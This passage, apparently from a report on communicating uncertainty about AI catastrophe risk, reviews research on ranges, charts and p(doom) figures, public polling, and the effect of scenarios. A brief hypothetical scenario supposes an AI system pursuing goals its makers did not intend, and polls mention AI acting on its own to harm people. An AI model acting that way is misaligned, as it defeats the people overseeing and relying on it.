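Ranges caused more alarm in studies of pollution, where the number describes a danger to the reader. *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1994) reports a study in which 180 people in Eugene, Oregon, read a simulated news story about "butydin", an invented chemical that had leaked into drinking water from a waste site. The story gave the added risk of cancer as one in a thousand or one in a million. Half the versions added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate. Of those who saw the range, 34% rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those who saw the single figure, and 73% were somewhat or very worried, compared with 58%.

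Those percentages come from only 92 of the 180 readers. Johnson and Slovic left out everyone who had missed the risk estimate or misremembered whether it was a single number or a range, so the two groups were no longer random samples of the same pool of readers. Many readers confuse the two. In an earlier experiment, 58.5% of the readers who noticed the risk estimate in a story that gave a single figure said it was a range.

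Johnson and Slovic's *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (2003) reports that ranges raised concern in one Oregon experiment and made no difference in two others. About half the Oregon respondents said they would believe the highest number was correct. But when they estimated the risk themselves, only 14% put it at or above the top of the range, so people evidently agree with a pessimistic statement more readily than they act on it.

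Some readers had a reason to focus on the top of the range. Half of the Oregon sample agreed that the government announces environmental risks only when they are high, and one focus-group member disregarded the lower bound of zero because officials "wouldn't have reported it if there was zero risk". Among readers who noticed the range, 66% thought that discussing it made the agency seem more honest, and 34% thought it made the agency seem less competent. Another focus-group member expressed both views in the phrase "the honest imbeciles".

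Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, measured how far a range shifts people's judgement. They asked 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine moving to one of two areas. For Area A, two studies disagreed about the risk of an environmental disease. Area B had a known risk, which a computer adjusted until the person found the two areas equally good. If the studies reported 110 and 240 cases per million, someone who averaged them would find the areas equally good when Area B's risk was 175 per million.

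When people read 110 first and 240 second, their average answer was 191, and 13 of 58 answered 240, the figure from the worse study. When others read 240 first, the average fell to 170, and only one in 29 answered 240. Averaging the two orders gives about 181, which is only six above the midpoint and within the margin of error. With a closer pair of studies, 150 and 200, the answers averaged about 178 in either order. Spread alone seems to raise perceived risk a little, and whichever figure comes last shifts it more, up or down. The median answer stayed at or near the midpoint throughout, so a minority of people accounts for most of the rise above it.

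In *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization*, Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021) expected a range to calm people. Some German students read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, while others read that the figure might be between 100 and 2,400. The range made no difference to fear, perceived risk or confidence in the assessors. Readers of the range may have focused on 2,400, or they may have paid little attention to either number.

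Readers sometimes narrow a range instead of drifting toward its upper end. Benjamin and Budescu found that people who had read conflicting or imprecise climate projections gave lower bounds that were too high and upper bounds that were too low. Their ranges were about a third too narrow when the projections were both imprecise and in conflict. A reader of "0.1% to 25%" might therefore fix on 25% or come away with something like 3% to 18%.

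### Why EFSA asks for a central estimate

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, has turned this research into instructions for its staff. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) tells communicators to always give the probability that the true value lies in a range, and to consider adding a central estimate. A range has no definite meaning without that probability, as the three intervals around the unemployment figure show.

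The central estimate is meant to keep people from fixing on one end of the range. Dieckmann and colleagues (2015) asked people which values inside a range they thought were most likely. Most thought either that all the values were equally likely or that the middle ones were more likely, but between 8% and 12%, depending on the risk, thought the values near the ends were more likely. When people also saw a best estimate and a confidence level, fewer thought that all the values were equally likely or that those near the ends were more likely. A central estimate also shows whether a distribution leans to one side. If the median of a range from 0.1% to 25% is 5%, the probability is concentrated near the bottom.

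Hart and colleagues advise against calling the central value in a range the "best estimate", because "best" is vague and may lead people to forget the rest of the range. They prefer "central estimate", with a note for better-informed readers on whether it is a mean, a median or the most likely value.

A range with a stated probability can also help people act. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment by Savelli and Joslyn in which people who saw a range of temperatures and its probability were more decisive, and more likely to issue a weather warning, than people who saw a single forecast. This counts against the idea that uncertainty alone stops people from acting. But the participants had one clear decision to make, about a hazard they knew well.

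EFSA's advice is based partly on judgement. Its reviewers found no study of how people understand a range of probabilities presented together with the experts' confidence in that range, and estimates of catastrophe from AI would often need to give both.

### What words add

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tries to make words precise by attaching numbers to them. On its scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers interpret the terms this way. According to Hart and colleagues' summary of the results, readers mostly don't. Different readers gave the same term very different numbers, the meanings of neighbouring terms overlapped, and some readers put terms in the wrong order.

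Readers also erred in a consistent direction, taking terms for high probabilities too low and terms for low probabilities too high. Giving them the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly, but their answers came closer to the official meanings when a number appeared beside each term. Readers disagreed more about negative terms such as "unlikely" than positive ones such as "likely". Most estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe fall at the low end of the scale, where the terms are negative and readers overestimate the probability, so "very unlikely" would probably suggest a higher risk than the expert meant. EFSA's rule is to put the number before the word, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English speakers interpret that order more consistently.

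Words also carry information besides likelihood. Ho and colleagues warn that the language of uncertainty may itself confuse people, and one source of confusion is direction. Hart and colleagues describe research by Hohle and Teigen in which "more than" a certain percentage drew people's attention to the possibility that an event would happen, while "less than" drew it to the possibility that it wouldn't. People also took "more than" as a sign that the forecaster thought the chance was rising. An expert who believes the risk of catastrophe is 5% can truthfully say "more than 1%" or "less than 10%", but "more than 1%" will sound like a warning.

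Readers also use a range to judge how much the forecaster knows. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of verbal terms and numerical ranges, points out that a wide range for something that varies, such as the price of a flight, can show that the speaker knows the subject, while a wide range for something fixed, such as the distance to the destination, shows that she doesn't. AGI, if it comes, will arrive on one date, so readers will probably, and correctly, take a range of 26 years as a sign of ignorance.

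Expressing doubt in words can do harm even when giving a numerical range doesn't. In another experiment, Wiedemann and colleagues told students either that mobile phone radiation can cause headaches or that it is only likely to. The second group had less confidence in the assessors' competence. In a third experiment, students who read that nobody could say conclusively whether safety limits gave enough protection were more fearful. Explaining the gaps in knowledge made the text harder to understand and didn't calm them.

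### Fan charts and their rivals

A fan chart shows a forecast as a line that opens into a shaded band, which widens further into the future. The Bank of England has used fan charts for inflation, but in 2024 a review by the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended that it stop. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank staff paper, tested six displays of an invented inflation forecast on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The figures below are estimates for the public.

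| Display | Ease of understanding (1–7) | Found the most likely value | Chose the right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.2 | 80% | not shown in chart |
| Fan chart (70% and 90% bands) | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Line with a 99% range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot of nine forecasters | 4.2 | 78% | not shown in chart |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

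People found the single line easiest, but it misled them most. Half the public thought it showed little uncertainty, when it contained no information about uncertainty. The dot plot, with one dot for each forecaster's most likely value, showed how far forecasters disagreed, but many people read it as showing low uncertainty about inflation itself. People would be likely to misread a chart with one dot for each AI expert in the same way. With both the line and the dot plot, more than three-quarters of the public gave a probability even though the chart contained no basis for one. The fan chart was the best all-round choice, although half the public still got the probability wrong.

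For the second part of the study, McMahon and colleagues followed 1,600 British participants through four stages:

1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation figures and past central bank forecasts, then predicted inflation for the next three years.
2. They saw the bank's new forecast, either as single values or as a fan chart with a 70% or 90% band, and could revise their predictions.
3. They learned the first year's actual inflation, which missed the forecast by a random amount, and could revise again.
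4. They saw the bank's updated forecast and made their last changes.

The researchers measured how close people's predictions were to the bank's. For the last year, 65% were within half a percentage point at the start. That share rose to 90% after the first forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss, and rose to 84% after the update.

Before the miss, people who had seen a fan chart made predictions about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's than people who had seen single values. After a large, unexpected jump in inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, their predictions were 0.25 points closer. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, with a small disadvantage at first and a larger benefit when the forecast goes wrong. The benefit appeared only after misses of this kind. Misses of all kinds taken together showed no reliable difference, and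 by the fourth stage the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

Fan charts also made people a little less overconfident. When asked for bounds that would almost certainly contain the true value, between 65% and 75% of participants chose ranges narrower than the middle half of past inflation figures. A 90% fan chart widened participants' ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle half, while a 70% chart had little effect. Both charts preserved trust in the forecast about equally well after a miss.

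Other studies give reasons for caution about charts. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* (Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin, 2015) found that forecast users tend to prefer formats they already know, and cites research showing that these are not always the ones they understand best. It also describes people who mistook the upper and lower bounds of a temperature forecast for the day's high and low. In Johnson and Slovic's butydin experiment, adding a simple graphic lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the story from 3.84 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale.

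### One estimate in five formats

Suppose a panel of experts estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median answer is 5%, and nine in ten give a figure between 0.1% and 25%. The predictions are extrapolations from unemployment, pollution and inflation.

- **"The experts put the risk at 5%."** People would find this easiest to understand, and about half might suppose that the experts were fairly sure. If a later panel said 12%, the first would probably lose more credibility than if it had given a range.
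- **"The experts put the risk between 0.1% and 25%."** Most readers would settle somewhere in the middle, which is well above the median. A minority, perhaps a fifth, would take 25% as the truth. Fewer would do so if the sentence ran from 25% down to 0.1%. Trust in the number would fall slightly.
- **"The median estimate is 5%, and nine in ten experts gave figures between 0.1% and 25%."** Trust would hardly change, and fewer readers would treat every value as equally likely. Some would remember only the 5%. Others might mistake the spread of answers for 90% confidence in the range.
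- **"A catastrophe is unlikely, but the risk could be a lot higher or lower."** This would lower trust most. On the IPCC's scale the whole range counts as "unlikely", but on EFSA's finer version it covers four separate terms, from "almost impossible" to "unlikely". Readers would choose very different numbers, and the word would turn their attention to the catastrophe not happening.
- **A bar from 0.1% to 25% with a mark at 5%.** The reaction would depend on the axis. On a scale from 0 to 100% the bar might reassure people, as in the cancer experiment. On an ordinary scale the mark would sit a fifth of the way up the bar, but on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by ten, it would sit about 70% of the way up. Members of Johnson and Slovic's focus group thought that a risk looked greater when its mark was higher on the graph.

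A fan chart would work only if the panel had given probabilities for several dates. It would then need a caption explaining that the band shows disagreement between experts, because readers of inflation charts expect the band to show possible outcomes.

### Errors that can be measured

The strongest of these studies used quantities whose error statisticians can measure. The range around an unemployment figure follows from the size of the survey, and a much larger survey could check it. In the Bank of England experiment, a computer model produced the inflation figures, so a 90% band contained 90% of simulated outcomes. The bank's forecasts were also the best possible ones given the model, so people were right to stay close to them. Nobody can show that a panel's median estimate for an AI catastrophe is the best possible one, and keeping the public close to it would not be a success if it were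 mistaken.

The fan chart's benefit also depends on people seeing a forecast miss. Inflation figures come out every month, and a forecast of next year's AI capabilities can visibly miss within a couple of years. But an estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 can't visibly miss for decades unless the catastrophe happens.

The pollution studies are closer to AI, because their ranges came from conflicting studies or gaps in knowledge. In those studies, a minority of readers took the worst figure as the truth. But the ranges still had definite end points, which an honest expert on AI may not have. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a study of sea-level rise in which people accepted a forecast more readily when it included the best and worst cases, but not when they also learned that some of the uncertainty could not be quantified.

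## A single probability of catastrophe

Ranges and charts are rare in public debate about AI risk. People are much more likely to hear one person's p(doom), as they did in September 2026 when news outlets repeated Hubinger's figure of more than 10%.

### What p(doom) leaves out

To check a forecast, people need to know which event it concerns, what period it covers, what conditions it depends on and what evidence it is based on. When someone gives only a percentage for p(doom), people have to guess the rest.

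A single probability of catastrophe most obviously omits a definition of the event. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who gave extinction a 2% chance, and permanent loss of control without extinction a further 15%, could truthfully report a p(doom) of either 2% or 17%.

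The period a probability covers matters just as much. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years would reach about 54% by 2100, so two people who quoted those figures would seem to disagree even though they assumed the same yearly risk.

Forecasters also make assumptions about what people will do. LEAP's experts, for example, thought a catastrophe much more likely if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. A forecaster may also be estimating the risk if people ignore her warning, in which case the risk should fall if they listen. A percentage also doesn't show whether the forecaster studied the question for years or considered it only briefly.

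### Why give a number at all?

The best argument for numbers is that words let people disagree without noticing. Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A listener who puts the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 1% would take that to mean a small fraction of 1%. One who puts it at 30% might take it to mean 5%, and both could think LeCun agreed with them.

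Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends published estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a common set of probabilities to refer to. With one, a person can say she is far less worried than the forecasters and explain what she thinks they missed.

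Numbers also make it easier to see when a forecaster has changed her mind. If her estimate drops from 10% to 4% over two years, the revision is clear, but if she calls the risk "serious" both times, readers can't tell whether her view has changed.

Seeing a disagreement doesn't resolve it, however. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

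### Are the numbers only guesses?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can come from the frequency of past cases, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, and no accepted theory gives the odds, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than other people's.

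Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with weather forecasts, which rest on physics and long records. She thinks that combining many experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. Some people who give such numbers partly agree. In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, put the risk at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "just making a wild guess".

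A single probability may also carry false authority. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, will treat a senior safety researcher's "10%" as an expert estimate. But no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

A forecaster's record on other unlikely events wouldn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no disasters would have been 37% if the first forecaster's figures were right and 90% if the second's were. The result favours the second forecaster by a factor of about 2.5, which is too little to change a firm opinion.

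Defenders of numbers can reply that people who refuse to state a guess still make one. A minister who rejects a precaution because the danger is "remote" has also guessed, but too vaguely for anyone to compare the guess with other estimates. Lohn accepts that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but he wants them to report more than a probability.

Critics can answer that the minister needs only to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify the precaution. An incident-reporting rule imposes so little burden that it is worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%, so the minister doesn't need a p(doom) to adopt one. A long pause might be justified at 25% but not at 0.1%. The quality of the estimate therefore matters most for the most burdensome policies, where critics are most reluctant to rely on it.

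### How the question changes the answer

Lay estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament and asked for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten reference points, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than 2%. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested that percentages might inflate the high estimates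 by anchoring people on numbers between 1 and 99.

The follow-up both changed the format and added reference points, so it can't show which change mattered more. People typing a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while people who have just seen lightning as a reference point may feel that extinction should be less likely still. An answer of 1 in 30 million makes extinction less likely than a baby growing up to be president. Neither answer looks like a settled opinion. People who have thought hard about AI and work with probabilities would probably change their answers less, but the institute hadn't run the same test on its experts.

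When people read a risk instead of estimating it, odds seem to have the opposite effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20 people" as riskier than "5%", and "5 in 100" as riskier than "1 in 20". The paper recommends giving the same figure in more than one format. That advice is hard to apply to extinction, because "10 in every 100 people will die" describes a different event. A writer would have to say something like "in 10 of 100 possible futures, everyone dies", and the evidence on ordinary medical risks may not apply to such a sentence.

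AI researchers' estimates also depend on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that gave each participant one of three similar questions. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another was about the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second question covers only some of the ways in which AI advances could cause the disaster, so its probability can't be higher. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Describing a specific cause may make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

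*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using an adapted version of the broader question. The average answer beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains a lot of the gap. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, offered bands such as 40–60% instead of a blank space, and asked the question more than two years later.

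The same set of answers can support very different headlines. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an American survey in which the most common estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 17% chose AI, 38% climate change and 55% nuclear war.

### The warnings of September 2026

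On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and wrote on X that the companies building AI were gambling with people's lives. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported that 100 million people saw his posts. *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by The National, called his message the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from the industry.

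Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied publicly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. In the post that Shendruk quotes, Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that he personally put the probability of this above 10% within the next decade.

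Hubinger specified an event and a period, and used "personally" to mark the figure as his own opinion. His wording still left some doubt about the event, because "could kill all humans" might mean either that AI will be able to do it or that AI will do it. The first is a much weaker claim, but most of the coverage used the second reading.

It is unclear whether Hubinger's 10% assumed a lack of safeguards. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, explains that Hubinger considered the current risk low and saw the danger in future systems without proper safeguards. If the 10% applied only to a world without safeguards, and that world had an even chance of coming about, the overall risk might be nearer 5%. If he had already allowed for the chance of good safeguards, it would be 10%. Maxwell's headline also dropped "more than" and said "there's"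 a 10% chance, whereas Hubinger had said what he thought the chance was. A BBC report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) kept both qualifications.

Within about a week, other writers had changed the claim itself. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and made the deadline about six years earlier, although the article attributes the number correctly. Shendruk, while criticising the statistic, also changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

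Rebuttals soon followed, including a 13 September essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, which Gold describes as being about how irresponsible it was for technologists to spread such fear. Gold published a post the next day, and Shendruk did so on 16 September. Shendruk added that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had not supported that claim for individual readers.

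### What the polls measured

Pollsters began asking about the warnings within a week. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by Public First for Politico. The other main results appeared in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

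| Source | Date (2026) | What Americans judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune (Public First for Politico) | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| YouGov (for *The Economist*) | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
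| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

We can infer little about people's own p(doom) from these answers. Public First asked 2,064 adults to choose a word, and one person's "moderate" risk may be 1% while another's is 30%. In the Quinnipiac poll, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably be very concerned about it. The CBS figure is about harm to people, which could fall far short of extinction.

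Pollsters also can't infer what people want to do from how worried they are. In Public First's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The public wasn't too paralysed to have preferences, though supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort.

Before the warnings, people had treated the risk as real but not urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since voters may care a great deal about the risk but still put the cost of living and health care first,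 or may think politicians can do nothing about it.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* offers another explanation. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants wanted society to do much more to prevent extinction. But they thought the chance of extinction would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. Someone with that threshold who accepted Hubinger's 10% would want more done about AI without making it the highest priority.

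None of the September polls had a control group, so they can't show how the warnings affected opinion. Repeating a poll with the same wording can show whether opinion has changed, but other events may have caused the change. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and other AI news was reaching the public that month. Quinnipiac reports a comparison with March for only one question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answer had barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm.

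Quinnipiac's 73% is hard to compare with an earlier YouGov result because the questions differed. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported in March that 41% were concerned about any technology actually causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac later asked about AI that could "potentially threaten" survival. Some of the 32-point difference comes from the wording, but nobody knows how much.

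Hubinger's post would be a good basis for an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to read only his first sentence, that AI could kill all humans, or the same sentence followed by "more than 10% within the next decade". A control group would read something unrelated. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of adding the number, which none of the polls can show.

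### Is dismissal becoming political?

The clearest change over time is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Almost all of the change came from worry becoming more common among liberals, with little sign that conservatives have started to dismiss a danger they once took seriously. Some conservatives might have become more concerned if they hadn't discounted the warnings, but a poll can't show that. The mix of people who call themselves liberal or conservative may also have changed over the three years.

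YouGov's figures also don't separate reasoned sceptics from people who ignore the subject because the experts can't agree.

Other evidence does suggest that a message's source matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes how a message-testing firm tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The result predates Hubinger's post, and the report gives advice on persuasion, so the result is better evidence about that argument than about warnings in general.

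The political divide also began before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, and that attitudes had since shifted along party lines. President Trump has played down fears about AI, which gives his supporters a cue they didn't have in 2023.

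Still, opinion does not split cleanly. Public First found that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters. Engagious found that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some people who set aside the extinction argument may therefore support the same precautions for other reasons.

### Belief and Plausibility

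Lohn would keep the probability but also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. His method comes from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that distinguishes a lack of evidence for something from evidence against it.

Lohn calls the lowest probability that the die player could give for rolling a star Belief (1/6) and the highest Plausibility (4/6). The gap between them, 3/6, measures her ignorance about the three hidden faces.

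Lohn writes an expert's view of catastrophe as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*]. *C* is certainty that it will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the other quantities follow from them:

- Belief = *C*
- Plausibility = *C* + *I*, which is the same as 1 − *N*
- Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The probability formula leaves ignorance out and compares only the evidence on each side. For the die, it gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3. Two very different experts can also arrive at the same probability:

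| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert A: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert B: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Expert A believes she knows everything relevant and that chance will decide the rest. Expert B has almost no evidence either way, and the little he has is three to one against catastrophe. Both would answer "25%" if asked for their p(doom). The difference matters to a government because more research could easily change B's estimate but could hardly change A's.

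Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities may agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gets a probability of 0.1%, while a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gets 25%. Their Belief is identical, and they differ only over how much evidence suggests that things will turn out well. If the real experts were like this, they could argue about what makes AI safe instead of whether it might be dangerous. But nobody asked the two groups for triplets, and given their reasons, Lohn thinks it more likely that their levels of Belief do differ.

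The method's probability formula gives strange answers when an expert has no evidence against catastrophe. An expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999] gets a probability of 100% despite knowing almost nothing. A different rule, which divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes, would give that expert about 50%. It would also give Expert B about 50% and leave Expert A at 25%, whereas Lohn's rule gives the two experts the same probability.

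Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Lohn considers two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

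Lohn expects the public to pick up the vocabulary easily because "belief" and "plausibility" are already everyday words, but their familiarity could just as easily mislead people. In ordinary English, a plausible event is one that might well happen, so a headline calling an AI catastrophe "99.7% plausible" would sound like a prediction of disaster, when Expert B meant that he could rule out almost nothing. Lohn suggests that alarmingly large plausibility numbers might motivate stronger policy, which is a reason to make sure people understand them first. Readers might also treat 0.1% and 99.7% as the ends of a range, and some would probably focus on the higher number, as a minority did in the pollution studies.

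Lohn reports no test with lay readers and says he had not yet seen anyone apply these terms to AI risk. An experiment could compare the terms with plain sentences. Some readers would see the two triplets with definitions. Others would read that one expert "puts the risk at 25% and doubts that more research would change this", while the other "says 25% but has almost no evidence either way". Researchers would then ask both groups which expert's estimate a new study was more likely to change. If readers of the plain sentences answered correctly at least as often, communicators could convey what Lohn wants to add without teaching anyone a new meaning of "belief".

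## Scenarios with and without probabilities

A scenario describes a course of events that could lead to a catastrophe, and it can be given with or without a probability. A percentage alone, such as Hubinger's 10%, does not explain how the catastrophe would come about.

For a town beside a river, a forecaster might give a 1% chance each year that the river will rise over the flood wall. A scenario writer might describe a wet March, a blocked culvert and an evacuation at night, without implying that any of it will happen. A climate scientist might write a storyline, which follows an event from its physical causes, for example by working out how deep last winter's flood would have been in a world two degrees warmer. An engineer who wants a worst case picks the most damaging flood she thinks possible. Readers who miss these differences may mistake the scenario, the storyline or the worst case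 for a forecast.

### Why a story seems likelier than it is

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously won a championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Carroll attributes the effect to people judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

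Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such studies and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. They neglect the alternatives, so they become more confident in the outcome. Someone absorbed in a long scenario probably does much the same, though most of these experiments asked people to imagine or explain an outcome themselves.

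The change can last and affect behaviour. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites a study in which people who had been asked to explain social theories remained more confident in them a week later. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break alone.

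Suppose a story about AI has five steps: a company automates its programming, which greatly speeds up its research; the resulting system has goals its makers did not intend; staff notice warning signs; managers press on anyway; and a government puts the system in charge of its defences. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely may therefore wrongly expect the ending to come about this way. Adding a sixth step at 70% would lower the chance to about 12%, though it might make the story more persuasive by explaining how one event led to another.

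The 17% applies only to that exact story. If ten other routes to the same ending each had a 2% chance, and no two of the eleven could happen together, the ending would have a 37% chance. Dismissing an outcome because one account of it is improbable is therefore also a mistake.

### Climate scenarios and their missing probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to rank them by likelihood. A year later, its projections of warming by 2100 ran from 1.4°C to 5.8°C. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the dangerous part of the range was. He argued that if the experts would not estimate this, other people would make their own guesses.

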